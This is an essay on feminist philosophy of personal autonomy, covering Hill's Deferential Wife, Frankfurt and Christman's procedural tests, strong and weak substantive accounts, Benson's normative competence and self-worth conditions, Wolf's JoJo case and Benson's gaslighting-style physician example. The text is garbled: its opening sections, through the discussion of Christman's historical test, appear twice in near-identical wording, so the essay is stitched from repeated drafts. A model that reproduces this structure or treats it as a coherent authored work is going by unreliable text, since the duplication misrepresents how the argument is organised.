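# Self-worth, self-trust and normative competence as conditions of autonomy

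## What does it mean to say that autonomy depends on how a person regards herself?

A person is autonomous, or self-governing, when she acts on motives, reasons or values that are her own. The word comes from ancient Greek, where it described self-governing city states, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, it was commonly applied to persons only from the European Enlightenment. Immanuel Kant used it to mean the capacity of a rational will to give itself the moral law. Most philosophers who write about autonomy today mean something more ordinary, which a person can show or fail to show in choosing a job, a religion or a husband, and which an immoral person can also have.

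Whether someone counts as autonomous affects how others may treat her. People generally think they should let an autonomous adult make her own mistakes, while they may step in to protect a small child. Partly for this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) holds that any plausible account of basic autonomy must include most adults. The same entry divides the usual conditions into competency conditions, which concern abilities such as reasoning and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which concern whether the desires a person acts on are really hers. In the 1990s several philosophers, among them Paul Benson, Trudy Govier and Carolyn McLeod, argued that these conditions are not enough. A woman might reason well and approve of her own desires, yet still fail to govern her life because she does not think herself fit to govern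 it.

### The Deferential Wife

In *Servility and self-respect*, first published in 1973, Thomas Hill (1991) asked whether servility could be as much a vice as arrogance. Much of the debate concerns his best-known example, an imaginary wife who puts her husband's wishes first in everything. She buys the clothes he likes, invites his guests and moves to a new city for his career, counting her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. She seldom forms interests or ideals of her own, and when she does she ranks them below his. He does not defer to her in other matters in return.

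*Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate* (Daventry, 2020) quotes a longer passage from Hill that makes the deferential wife harder to explain away. She readily agrees that women are the mental and physical equals of men, if not their superiors, but she believes that a woman's proper role is to serve her family. She is happy and proud because she thinks she does this well.

Philosophers usually add some stipulations. Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, asks the reader to assume that nobody threatens her, that she does not fear a ruinous divorce, and that deference is not merely the best of several bad options. He admits that this is unrealistic, since many and probably most women who commit themselves to unequal relationships do face such pressures. But the assumptions remove every external obstacle, so if she still lacks autonomy, the explanation must lie in her values or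 in how she came to hold them. Many readers feel that she does lack it, though it has proved surprisingly difficult to say why.

### Procedural accounts

On a procedural account, a choice is autonomous if it came from, or would survive, the right kind of reflection. These accounts are normally content-neutral, meaning they never rule out a preference because of what it is for. They have dominated the field since the 1970s.

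In Harry Frankfurt's version, people can have desires about their own desires. A smoker's desire for a cigarette is a first-order desire. She may also have a second-order desire not to want the cigarette, or at least not to be moved to act by the craving. If she smokes anyway, she acts on a desire she does not identify with, and in this respect she does not govern herself. For Frankfurt, a person acts autonomously when she identifies wholeheartedly with the desire that moves her.

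The Deferential Wife easily passes Frankfurt's test for autonomy. She wants to please her husband, and she wants to be moved by that desire. The philosopher Andrea Westlund thought her remarkable partly because she seems so free of ambivalence about her role. On Frankfurt's account, this lack of conflict counts in favour of her autonomy.

Critics found two other difficulties with Frankfurt's account. First, a hypnotist could implant both a desire and wholehearted approval of it, and the victim would satisfy his condition. Second, if a first-order desire needs a check because it might have come from someone else, the second-order desire seems to need the same check, and so on in a regress.

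John Christman answered by looking at how a person came to have a desire. On his test, a desire is authentically her own if she did not resist its development while paying attention to how it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. He later replaced resistance with alienation, so that a desire fails the test if she would judge it negatively or recoil from it emotionally after reflecting critically on the process that gave it to her. This handles the hypnotist case reasonably well, since most people would object on learning what he had done.

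Whether the Deferential Wife is autonomous on Christman's test depends on her biography, which Hill did not supply. Suppose her mother and her church taught her to serve, and she learns exactly how this teaching shaped her. If she is horrified, her deference was not her own, but she may well be grateful, in which case the test counts her as autonomous. Benson objected in 1991 that the test fails exactly where oppressive norms are most deeply absorbed, because a person who has absorbed them thoroughly would not resist the process even if she saw it clearly. I think most readers will find this a strong objection against anyone who began with the conviction that the Wife is not autonomous.

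## What does it mean to say that autonomy depends on how a person regards herself?

Personal autonomy is self-government. A person is autonomous when she acts on motives, reasons or values that are her own. The word comes from ancient Greek, where it described self-governing city states. It became a common description of persons only in the European Enlightenment, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*. Immanuel Kant used it to mean the capacity of a rational will to give itself the moral law. Most philosophers who write about autonomy today mean something more ordinary, which even an immoral person can have, and which a person can show or fail to show in choosing a job, a religion or a husband.

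Whether someone counts as autonomous affects how others may treat her. People generally think they should let an autonomous adult make her own mistakes but may step in to protect a small child. Partly for this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) holds that any plausible account of basic autonomy must include most adults. The entry divides the usual conditions for autonomy into competency conditions, which concern abilities such as reasoning and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which concern whether the desires a person acts on are really hers. In the 1990s several philosophers, including Paul Benson, Trudy Govier and Carolyn McLeod, argued that a person's attitude to herself also matters. On their view, a woman might have every skill of reflection and still fail to govern her life because she does not trust her own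 judgement or think herself fit to act on it.

### The Deferential Wife

Much of the debate concerns an imaginary wife, the best-known example in Thomas Hill's (1991) *Servility and self-respect*. The essay, first published in 1973, asks whether servility can be as much a vice as arrogance. The wife puts her husband's wishes first in everything. She buys the clothes he likes, invites his guests and moves to a new city for his career, counting her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. She seldom forms interests or ideals of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. He does not defer to her in other matters in return.

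*Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate* (Daventry 2020) quotes a passage from Hill that makes the deferential wife's attitude harder to explain away. She readily agrees that women are mentally and physically equal to men, if not superior. But she believes that a woman's proper role is to serve her family, and much of her happiness comes from thinking that she does it well.

Philosophers usually add stipulations. Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, asks the reader to assume that nobody threatens her, that she does not fear a ruinous divorce, and that deference is not just her least bad option. He admits that this is unrealistic, since many and probably most women who commit themselves to unequal relationships do so under such pressures. But the assumptions remove the external obstacles, so if she still lacks autonomy, the explanation must lie in her values or in how she came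 to hold them. Many readers feel that she does lack it, but it has proved difficult to say why.

### Procedural accounts

On a procedural account, a choice is autonomous if it came from, or would survive, the right kind of reflection. These accounts are normally content-neutral, meaning they rule out no preference because of what it is for. They have dominated the field since the 1970s.

Harry Frankfurt's version distinguishes first-order desires, such as a smoker's desire for a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are about other desires. The smoker may also wish that her craving did not move her. If she smokes anyway, she acts on a desire she does not identify with, and in this respect she does not govern herself. For Frankfurt, a person acts autonomously when she identifies wholeheartedly with the desire that moves her.

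The Deferential Wife easily passes Frankfurt's test for autonomy. She wants to please her husband, and she wants that desire to move her to act. The philosopher Andrea Westlund found her remarkable partly because she seems so free of ambivalence about her role, and on Frankfurt's account this lack of conflict counts in favour of her autonomy.

Critics have raised two other objections to Frankfurt's condition. First, a hypnotist could implant both a desire and wholehearted approval of it, and the victim would still satisfy the condition. Second, if a first-order desire needs a check because it might have come from someone else, the second-order desire seems to need one for the same reason, and so on in an infinite regress.

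John Christman looked instead to the desire's history. On his test, a desire is authentically a person's own if she attended to how it developed and did not resist, or would not have resisted had she attended. In later work he replaced resistance with alienation. On this version, the desire is not authentically hers if she would judge it negatively or recoil from it emotionally when reflecting critically on the process that produced it. This seems to handle the case of the hypnotist, since most people would object on learning what he had done.

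Whether the Deferential Wife passes Christman's test depends on her biography, which Hill did not supply. Suppose that her mother and her church taught her to serve, and that she comes to see exactly how their teaching shaped her. If she is horrified, then by this test her deference was not her own. But she may well be grateful, and then she counts as autonomous. Benson objected in 1991 that the test fails for people who have absorbed oppressive norms most thoroughly, because they would probably not resist the process even if they saw it clearly.

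That objection will persuade only someone who already doubts that such a person is autonomous, and some proceduralists have no such doubt. Marilyn Friedman accepts that a woman can autonomously choose subservience, or even to stay with an abusive husband, if the choice reflects what she really cares about. Friedman adds, however, that this woman is less autonomous than one who rejects norms that devalue autonomy.

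### Strong substantive accounts

On a strong substantive account, the content of some preferences prevents them from being autonomous. In *Feminist Intuitions and the Normative Substance of Autonomy*, Benson (2005) gave the definition that later writers use, on which the preferences and values a person can act on autonomously are "subject to direct normative constraints". Weak substantive accounts also include a normative condition on autonomy, but they do not directly constrain what a person may prefer.

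On strong accounts, the Deferential Wife is not autonomous, but their defenders give different reasons. According to Natalie Stoljar, the wife acts on a false norm of womanhood that ties a woman's worth to her ability to please men. Susan Babbitt argues that a life of subservience is against the wife's objective interests, and that she could not see this even with full information and good reasoning, because habitual servility has become her sense of who she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* puts Hill in this group too, because he traced her failing to the moral mistake of not treating herself as an equal. But Hill was asking what is wrong with servility, and a person could agree with his answer without holding that servile people lack autonomy.

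Suppose that serving her husband really does express the wife's deepest self, and that the norm behind it is false. Her false belief is a defect, but Garnett asks why it is a defect of self-government. Autonomy and the ability to recognise true values are both good, but a theorist needs an argument that they are the same good. Without one, the theorist seems to have changed the subject. Garnett thinks that procedural theorists have the opposite problem. Human psychology is so plastic that almost any attitude, including deference, can become part of a person's true self, so a theory of government by the true self cannot systematically exclude deference.

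### Why feminists looked for a middle position

Early feminist writers often distrusted the idea of autonomy because it seemed to glorify the self-made man who needs nobody and to devalue lives built around caring for others. By the 1990s many had decided to rework the idea, because they needed it to explain what oppression does to people. Oppression takes away options, and it can also damage a woman's capacity to direct her own life. A theory on which the Deferential Wife is fully autonomous leaves that second harm largely unexplained.

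Strong accounts explain it, but they have an implication that many feminists did not want to accept. If some preferences are non-autonomous whatever the woman thinks about them, the theorist appears to be telling women what to want. The philosopher Uma Narayan later described the Pirzadi, a Sufi community in India whose women live in relative seclusion and veil in public. The women acknowledge that these practices limit their education and movements, but also value the propriety and standing they gain from them. Narayan warned against treating such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". Friedman similarly argued that a demanding theory of autonomy would lead people to regard more of their neighbours as failures at personhood, and so to respect fewer of them.

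Daventry is not persuaded by the appeal to respect. Critics of a moral theory ask whether it is true; they do not reject it as disrespectful because it implies that many people act wrongly. She argues that using disrespect as evidence against a theory of autonomy requires knowing whose autonomy it is disrespectful to deny before knowing what autonomy is. Her argument weakens one popular motive for avoiding strong accounts, but it does not answer Garnett, who questions whether false values have anything to do with self-government. Garnett's complaint is a separate reason to look for the damage somewhere other than in a woman's preferences.

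### Weak substantive accounts

In work from 1994, Benson held that a free agent must have a sense of her own worthiness to act. This involves "regarding oneself as being competent to answer for one's conduct" in light of demands that, as she sees it, others might appropriately make. The requirement is normative because it concerns worth and accountability, but it does not require any particular preferences, so a person can meet it and still want foolish or wicked things.

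On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy if she does not treat herself as worthy to be the author of her conduct, even if her ability to reason is intact and she has reflected on her deference and endorsed it.

Hill's deferential wife could be either of two women. One serves her husband because she believes that service is her calling, and she is ready to defend that belief as her own. The other serves him because she assumes that her view of how to live is not worth anyone's attention, including her own. Both women want and do the same things. On a strong account neither is autonomous, while on Frankfurt's both may be, provided that each is wholehearted. On Benson's account of self-worth, the second woman lacks autonomy, while the first at least meets the self-worth condition. Hill's description does not settle which woman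 he had in mind. Her pride and her ready reply to feminist critics suggest the first, but her habit of forming no interests of her own suggests the second.

Some weak accounts require an ability rather than an attitude, such as the ability to recognise and apply the standards relevant to one's conduct. Philosophers dispute whether weak accounts avoid restricting what an autonomous person can prefer.

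### Self-worth and its neighbours

Writers on this subject use several words for favourable attitudes toward oneself, and everyday English tends to run them together.

- **Self-worth**, in Benson's sense, is regarding oneself as competent to answer for what one does, and so as worthy to act.
- **Self-respect** is valuing oneself as the moral equal of everyone else, with the same basic rights and the same claim to decent treatment.
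- **Self-esteem** is a good opinion of oneself, which may rest on one's looks, work, character or popularity.
- **Self-confidence** is the expectation that one will manage some task.
- **Self-trust** is reliance on one's own judgement and competence.

McLeod has a more demanding notion of self-trust. In *Self-Trust and Reproductive Autonomy* (1999), she argues that to trust someone is to be optimistic about her moral integrity as well as her competence, and that this makes trust a moral attitude, unlike confidence or mere reliance. She extends the idea to trust in oneself. A surgeon might be confident in her skill at operating but lack self-trust in McLeod's sense, because she doubts that she would stand by her values and speak up if a senior colleague made a mistake.

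The Deferential Wife has self-esteem, since she thinks well of herself for being good at her role, but she may still lack self-respect. In *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill (2012) names two ways this can happen: a person may be unaware of her standing as an equal, or she may be aware of it but value it less than she should. A woman who cheerfully grants that women are equal to men but gives her own wishes almost no weight seems closer to the second case. She would meet the condition for autonomy if it were self-esteem, but might not if it were self-respect.

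### Causing autonomy and being part of it

The claim that autonomy depends on an attitude toward oneself, such as self-trust, can mean two things. The attitude might be a cause of autonomy, helping a person to do whatever self-government consists in. Or it might be constitutive of autonomy, which means that having the attitude is part of what governing oneself is. Sleep, for example, helps cause a pianist to play in time, while keeping to the beat is part of what playing in time is.

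Govier's argument is close to the causal reading. She holds that autonomy is a matter of critical reflection, and that a person cannot carry reflection through without "a reliance on one's own critical reflection and judgment". People who have suffered contempt or assault often lose that reliance, which impairs their reflection. Benson makes the constitutive claim. He uses cases of self-doubt to argue that a woman whose reflection is unimpaired can lack autonomy solely because she has stopped regarding herself as fit to act.

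The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction about a person's social surroundings. Nearly everyone agrees that parents, friends and teachers help cause autonomy by fostering the capacities it requires. Marina Oshana makes the stronger claim that certain social conditions are part of the definition of autonomy, so a slave lacks it no matter how clear-headed and content he is.

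Different evidence bears on the two claims. If self-trust is a cause of good reflection, psychologists can investigate how large its effect is, and they may find people who reflect well without it. The causal claim allows that such people are autonomous, even though lacking self-trust made this less likely. They would be the decisive cases for the constitutive claim, but measuring how well they reason could not settle whether they govern themselves. The two claims also imply different remedies. If only reflection matters, a woman who distrusts her judgement might get by with a substitute, such as writing out her reasons before she decides. If Benson is right, she could write out excellent reasons and still not be governing herself, so long as she believed that she was not entitled to act on them.

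## What is normative competence, and why did Benson stop relying on it alone?

Before Benson wrote about self-worth, he had a different explanation of how a woman could reflect carefully and still fail to govern herself. She might lack normative competence, the ability to recognise and appreciate the standards that apply to her conduct and to use them in judging what to do. He developed the idea between 1984 and 1991, usually as an account of "free agency". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an account of autonomy too, because acting freely in Benson's sense means exercising agency that is one's own.

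The idea began as a proposal about free will. In his 1984 dissertation, whose abstract appears on PhilPeople's *Paul Benson*, Benson rejects the traditional view that the ability to do otherwise is what makes an action free, on the ground that anyone who acts intentionally has that ability. He suggested asking instead whether the person can criticise her possible actions by the standards that apply to them. To act freely, she must either do this competently or have control over her failure to do it. She must also have control over the action itself, meaning that her conduct would respond to the judgements she might reach if she thought critically about it.

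### The three abilities

In 1990 Benson described normative competence as "an array of abilities to be aware of applicable normative standards", to appreciate them, and to apply them to the available courses of action. Suppose a friend asks Nadia for a job reference. When they worked together, he was good company but often late.

Nadia first has to notice which standards apply. An employer will rely on her letter, so honesty matters in a way that it would not in a birthday card. Loyalty to her friend and fairness to the other applicants matter too. Someone who had never worked in an office might miss all this and treat the letter as a courtesy.

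Nadia also has to appreciate the standards. A person can know that references ought to be honest without seeing any point in it, as a tourist might know a local rule about shoes. Nadia understands what would be wrong with misleading the employer.

Then she has to apply what she understands to her options. She could write a glowing letter, write a frank one, or tell her friend to ask somebody else. If she is competent, she can see that leaving out his lateness would mislead the employer even if every sentence were true, and that refusing might hurt him more than a fair letter would. She need not do this consciously. On Benson's early account, she still acts freely if she dashes the letter off in five minutes, as long as it was in her control to stop and think.

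Benson connected these abilities to freedom by arguing that the power of our actions to reveal who we are, to ourselves and to others who might assess us, is central to free agency. If Nadia writes the glowing letter, she shows that she puts her friend ahead of honesty. The same letter would not show this if its writer thought references were a formality.

This makes competence partly social. The relevant standards vary with the area of life, and Benson located them in the viewpoints of the people and institutions the agent has concrete ties to, through friendship, family, work or neighbourhood. He thought this would suit feminists, who had complained that philosophers pictured the free agent as a solitary reasoner.

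### Wolf and the tyrant's son

The philosopher Susan Wolf defended a more demanding version. For her, the crucial ability is to track objective moral reasons, which hold whatever the agent's community believes. Her best-known argument concerns JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, Jo the First. JoJo accompanies his father on his daily rounds and grows up admiring him. As an adult, he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he answers with a resounding yes.

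JoJo therefore passes Frankfurt's test as easily as the Deferential Wife does. Wolf nevertheless doubted that JoJo is responsible for his actions, since it is unclear whether anyone with such a childhood could have turned out differently. JoJo did not create his own deepest self, but nobody does, and if responsibility required it, nobody would be responsible for anything. Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, offered sanity as a way around this requirement. Courts ask whether a defendant knew right from wrong, not whether he made himself into someone who knew it. JoJo lacks that knowledge and the ability to acquire it, so in Wolf's sense he is not fully sane.

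So two people can have equally little control over their values and yet differ in responsibility. A woman whose kind parents taught her that torture is wrong did not choose her upbringing either, but it left her able to see the moral facts. Wolf extended the point to Nazis, slaveholders and male chauvinists, who she thought were less than fully responsible because they could not help having the mistaken values their societies had given them.

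Wolf assumed that people who hear JoJo's story will agree about him. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, tested this by asking students at Bowling Green State University to rate his blameworthiness from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "somewhat blameworthy". When the story left out JoJo's childhood, the average rating was 5.8, and half the respondents gave the maximum. A second group read a version close to Wolf's original, but with the country entirely cut off from the outside world, and their average was 4.77, a statistically significant difference. The upbringing therefore reduced blame, which fits what Wolf wrote about slaveholders, but respondents still rated JoJo above "somewhat blameworthy" on average.

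The result counts less against Wolf than it might seem to. Faraci and Shoemaker report that their students resisted her conclusion mainly because they could not believe that JoJo was unable to see that torture is wrong. Survey respondents with the same doubt would have been rejecting a premise of the story, and they might still agree that a man who really could not see this would be blameless. The survey also covered only blame, so it doesn't show whether JoJo governs himself.

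Benson's version seems to lead to a different verdict on JoJo. Benson required only the ability to identify and use the norms appropriate to a given area of life, not the ability to track objective morality. If those are the norms of his father's court, JoJo may be highly competent. He knows when a ruler ought to look merciless and which insults call for prison, and he can judge his own conduct by those norms.

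### Why a competent person can still choose badly

Both versions require an ability, and people often have abilities they do not use. Nadia may understand that the glowing letter is misleading and send it anyway. Benson later wrote that "competence lies some distance short of perfect evaluative perception or responsiveness", so competent people can choose what is wrong and even value what is bad.

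Normative competence theories do not rule out any desire by its content, even when their standards are objective, as Wolf's are. This is why Benson did not class them as strong substantive accounts. If JoJo had a cousin who grew up abroad, knew that torture is wrong, and came home to run the prisons with the same enthusiasm, the two men would want and do the same things. On Wolf's view, only the cousin would be fully responsible, because only he could have recognised the reasons against it. He might show that ability in small ways, such as keeping foreign visitors out of the cellars or making excuses that would not occur to JoJo.

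The gap between ability and content can shrink, however, depending on what a theorist includes in the ability. Lee (2022) says in *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression* that Stoljar's version requires true beliefs as well as critical reflection. On this reading, a woman who sincerely accepts a false norm of femininity fails the requirement just by accepting it, which fits Stoljar's presentation of her theory as a strong substantive one. Benson's early account is less strict, since a person might hold a false norm while being quite able to see what is wrong with it.

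### The eighteen-year-old student

In a 1991 article on oppressive socialisation, Benson described an eighteen-year-old college student who excels in her work, has many friends, and "leads an active, challenging life". Yet she regularly feels bad about herself because she does not have "the right look". She also spends a great deal of time and money on straightening or curling her hair, improving her make-up technique, and trying to harden or soften her body.

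She is more ordinary than the wife in Hill's example, and her case is harder for the theorist. Nobody gives her orders, she plainly has a mind of her own, and she reasons well enough to succeed at college. A natural explanation is that she has absorbed the fashion industry's message that a woman's worth depends on her appearance, and now takes it as fact.

Benson aimed the case at Christman's historical test. Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) begins from the observation that nobody is self-made, so he could not disqualify a desire merely because other people had helped to produce it. His test depends instead on whether the person would resist the way she acquired the desire if she attended to it. Suppose that the student attends to how she came to care so much about her looks. She remembers the magazines, the compliments her prettier friends received, and her mother's diets.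 Since she believes that looks matter this much, she thinks these experiences taught her something true. She finds nothing to resist, so on Christman's test her desire is her own.

Christman also required that the person's failure to resist not result from factors that inhibit her reflection, and that the reflection be minimally rational and free of self-deception. He might say that the beauty industry has inhibited the student's reflection. But she reflects well about everything else, and her conclusion may be the only sign of inhibition. If it is, his test is no longer neutral about content. Christman would do better to look for independent signs, such as anxiety that makes her drop the subject whenever she starts to question it. Benson's description neither includes nor excludes such signs.

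Gary Watson suggests that an action is inescapably a person's own if it comes from her values and ends. This suggestion works no better for the student, because looking right is one of the things she values.

Normative competence could explain the student's problem more precisely. Her abilities may be intact when she judges an essay or a friend's behaviour but damaged when she judges her own body, because the only standard available to her there is one by which she condemns herself. This would explain how a clever and energetic person can lack self-government in one part of her life. It is also consistent with the view that oppression harms women without making them generally irrational.

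### Whose standards count?

Benson can say that the student lacks normative competence only if there is some other standard she ought to be able to recognise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear where Benson could get one. If the relevant norms come from the people and institutions around her, they may well include the norm that beauty is part of a woman's worth. She knows that norm in detail, cares about it, and applies it to herself skilfully every morning, so by that measure she is competent.

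Benson saw part of this problem himself. He wrote in 1990 that where prevailing norms trivialise women's experience and deny them dignity, free agency would seem to be "a self-destructive goal" for women. A woman would become freer by getting better at judging herself by norms that hold her in contempt. His remedy was for members of oppressed groups to develop alternative norms together, for example through consciousness-raising, in which women met to compare their experiences and look for common causes. He says in the article's abstract that his account shows why women's work of reclaiming their agency is "both difficult and possible in a sexist society".

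This is good practical advice, and it helps explain how people change. After a few evenings of hearing other women describe the same shame about their bodies, a woman may be able to ask for the first time whether the shame is deserved. But the advice does not explain why her competence should be measured by the group's norms rather than the magazine's. Benson could answer that the group's norms are true, but this would bring him close to Wolf and commit him to the objective standards he had managed without. Or he could answer that the group's norms are the woman's own, but the student would say the same about the norms she holds.

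There may be a middle position between these answers, because the student belongs to several communities at once. Her teachers admire her work and her friends like her company, and neither group is likely to judge her by her hair. She therefore already does very well by standards that apply to her, held by people with whom she has the concrete ties Benson had in mind. One could say that she lacks competence because she cannot apply those standards when she looks in the mirror. This explanation does not require objective value, but it works only for someone whose surroundings contain a rival standard. A girl in a community where everyone agreed about what women are for would still count as competent and free, though she is surely worse off than the student.

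### Responsibility and autonomy

A separate objection is that normative competence is a condition of moral responsibility, which its defenders have mistaken for a condition of autonomy. The origins of the theories give this objection some support. Wolf's essay on JoJo is about responsibility, and Fischer and Ravizza note in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason* that her later book, *Freedom within Reason*, sets out to solve the problems of free will and moral responsibility. Benson's dissertation likewise ends by describing responsibility as liability to a certain kind of criticism.

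A person can act autonomously without being responsible for what she does. Suppose a woman who has just moved to a new country offends her host by offering to pay for dinner. She did not know the custom and had no way of knowing it, so her lack of competence excuses her from blame. But nobody would conclude that the offer was not really hers, or that someone else was governing her when she made it.

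JoJo may be a larger example of the same thing. His upbringing might absolve him of some blame for the torture chambers, but that doesn't seem enough to show that his acts do not come from his own agency. He does what he wants, for reasons he endorses, and an entire country obeys him, so it is hard to say who governs him if he doesn't govern himself. His father's influence is one candidate, but the woman with kind parents also owes her values to them, and that doesn't seem to make her less self-governing.

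Lee raises a related problem for Stoljar. In an example from Diana Meyers, a man respects himself for dominating his wife and sometimes beats her to remind her of her place. His culture approves, and he does not see his own cruelty. He has absorbed a false norm as thoroughly as a woman who believes that she exists to serve, so on Stoljar's account both lack autonomy. Lee finds this implausible because the man's social position gives him powers and prospects that the woman lacks, and also makes him more liable for what he does. But this unequal power shows only that being an autonomous person takes more than competence. Stoljar could accept that and still hold that the man's judgement about women is as impaired as the woman's judgement about herself.

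How serious the confusion is depends on what a theory of autonomy is for. Wilson (2020), in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Respect*, points out that Frankfurt defined freedom by its role in determining who is morally responsible, and proposes asking what role autonomy has to play. Its role might be to explain when paternalism is justified, for instance, or what is wrong with oppression. Normative competence is a natural condition to look for when deciding whom to blame, but there is less reason to expect the same answer when asking what oppression has done to the student, since blaming her for buying make-up is not at issue.

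According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benson revised his account in 1994 because he wanted to keep autonomy and responsibility distinct. He now required a sense of worthiness to act, which a woman might lose while still being able to recognise and apply standards. That condition refers only to demands that she herself thinks others could appropriately make, so Benson no longer needs an outside standpoint to correct her. The drawback is that the student may meet the new condition too, as Stoljar later argued.

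The new condition is not very clearly separate from responsibility, since it is still about answering for what one does. PhilPeople lists a 2000 chapter by Benson with the subtitle "self worth and the social character of responsibility". He also still used normative competence to discuss blame, in a 2004 chapter on oppression and "diminished moral competence".

Normative competence also has a role in a theory of autonomy. A person cannot sensibly regard herself as able to answer demands she does not understand, so the attitude Benson described in 1994 presupposes some normative understanding. The attitude also seems too easy to have without the ability to answer those demands. JoJo has never doubted that he is fit to act and to answer any challenge he would think worth hearing. If feeling worthy to act were enough for autonomy, he would be a clear case of it. Anyone who finds that absurd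 will want to keep a competence condition alongside self-worth.

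## How can someone who reasons well lose her autonomy through self-doubt?

*Free Agency and Self-Worth* describes a woman who, unlike JoJo, doubts herself almost constantly, although her mind works as well as it ever did. Benson created her by altering the plot of a film, and her case led him to his 1994 condition.

### The film and the physician

In George Cukor's *Gaslight* (1944), Gregory wants the jewels his wife Paula has inherited, and he sets out to convince her that she is losing her mind. He gives her a brooch, secretly takes it from her handbag, and blames her for losing it. When she notices the gaslights dimming and brightening, he insists that nobody is in the attic. He slips his own watch into her bag, then pretends to find it there in front of their friends.

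In *Normative Isolation*, Bagnoli (2023) describes Paula's decline in stages. At first Paula argues with Gregory. As the apparent evidence mounts, she loses confidence, and after he makes her look deluded in public, she begins to feel unworthy as well as confused. The housemaid believes Gregory's story and treats Paula with hostility, which Paula takes as more proof. In the end she lets Gregory decide what is true. The story gave English the word "gaslighting", which means leading a person to doubt, without good reason, her own perception, judgement or sanity.

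Procedural theorists can explain what has happened to Paula without relying on what she wants. If she attended to how she came to think she was mad, as Christman's test requires, she would see that her husband had tampered with her bag. Nobody who saw that would accept the belief it produced, or the timid habits that grew out of the belief, so on Christman's test those habits are not her own.

Benson then removed the deceit from the example. In his version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the wife is excitable, imaginative and passionate, and "prone to emotional outbursts in public". Her husband, a physician, follows the medicine of his day and sincerely concludes that she is unstable and "hysterical". He treats her as if she were crazy. She trusts him and becomes helpless and disoriented. According to Allen's reply to Benson, *Free Agency and Self-Esteem* (2008),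 she comes to feel unworthy to act in front of other people and therefore avoids company.

Reviewing the process by which she came to accept the diagnosis no longer helps her. She remembers the scene she made at dinner, her husband's grave explanation afterwards, and the colleague and the textbook that supported it. Sensible people form most of their beliefs about their own health in this way, and she would be foolish to reject the process if the diagnosis were a weak heart. In Benson's words, she reached her view "on the basis of reasons that are valued by a scientific establishment". She trusts that establishment and is in no position to know that its medicine is wrong, so she has no evident reason to resist what it taught her.

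The case is also awkward for anyone who locates the damage in the wife's preferences. She wants to stay at home and let others decide things, but so do many contented people. A strong substantive theorist like Stoljar might reply that the diagnosis rests on a false norm that treats passionate women as sick. But the wife's difficulty doesn't seem to depend on that norm, since she would doubt herself just as much if her husband had diagnosed a rare brain disease that has nothing to do with being a woman.

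Doctors now debate a similar case, in which a doctor dismisses a patient's real complaint through bias, arrogance or ignorance. Some people call this "medical gaslighting". Practical Neurology's *The Myth of Medical Gaslighting* calls the phrase a misnomer, because the husband in the film deceives his wife on purpose and a doctor who gets a diagnosis wrong does not. That difference is relevant to how much to blame the doctor, but if Benson is right, it matters much less for the patient. She can end up as unsure of herself as Paula, and she may find it harder to recover, because there is no lie for her to uncover.

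### The argument step by step

With "autonomy" in place of Benson's "free agency", the argument can be set out like this:

1. The wife can still reflect on her motives and reason about them as well as before.
2. If she reflected on how she came to think herself unstable, she would not reject the process, because she relied on a husband and a science that she had reason to trust.
3. On a procedural account, a person acts autonomously if she reflects competently and would accept the way her motives arose.
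4. So on a procedural account, the wife acts autonomously when she withdraws from company and stops making decisions.
5. But she does not act autonomously, since she has become helpless and estranged from her own conduct.
6. So the procedural conditions are not sufficient for autonomy.
7. The best explanation of her loss is that she no longer regards herself as competent to answer for what she does.
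8. So autonomy requires a sense of one's own worthiness to act. The wife can still reflect, but she no longer thinks herself worthy to act, and this is why she does not govern herself.

Most of the dispute has been about the second step, but the seventh is also open to question. It is an inference to the best explanation, and there are other possible explanations. The philosopher Sarah Buss, for example, holds that people govern themselves by default and stop only when an affliction such as intense fear, anxiety or depression distorts their reasoning. The wife in Benson's example is helpless and disoriented. If that amounts to an affliction, Buss can explain why she lacks autonomy without mentioning self-worth.

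We can test Benson's explanation by imagining a calmer wife, who isn't frightened or sad and sleeps well. She has concluded that she isn't someone who should make decisions, much as another person might conclude that she can't sing. Buss would probably have to call this woman autonomous. Many people will still feel that something has gone wrong with her power to run her own life, and it is natural to describe what she has lost as self-worth. Anyone who doesn't feel this has less reason to accept Benson's conclusion, because the wife's distress is part of what makes the original case persuasive.

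### Shame and slavery

Benson added other cases, including shame, so that his conclusion would not rest on one story about Victorian medicine. Shame can make a man want to hide, or even disappear, so that nobody sees his weakness. Benson wrote that it tends to be disorienting, "disrupting behavior and producing confusion in thought". A man in this state may have good values and know what they are, yet feel that he has no right to act on them in front of anyone.

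A person can lose self-worth through shame without any false diagnosis, since he may really have done the thing he is ashamed of. But shame is weaker evidence than the physician case for the first step of Benson's argument. If shame confuses a man's thinking, his reflection is not intact, and Christman can say that he lacks autonomy for that reason. Benson would do better with an example of shame that leaves a person's thinking clear. A man who has been to prison might know exactly what he thinks about a plan to close the local school, but say nothing at the meeting because he feels that someone like him has forfeited the right to speak.

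Allen also points out that shame does not always reduce freedom. Sometimes a person faces a hard truth about himself and goes on disapproving of what he did, whatever other people think, and in doing so he seems to govern himself. Allen therefore takes Benson to mean an unhealthy shame that is out of proportion to the offence.

Slavery is a harder case to use because a slave is unfree whatever he thinks of himself. His master can sell him or have him whipped. To see what self-worth adds, one has to set the force aside and ask what years of degradation do to a person's belief that he is fit to direct his own affairs. The damage to that belief may outlast the force, so a man might be legally free and earning wages but still wait for someone to tell him whether he may leave the farm.

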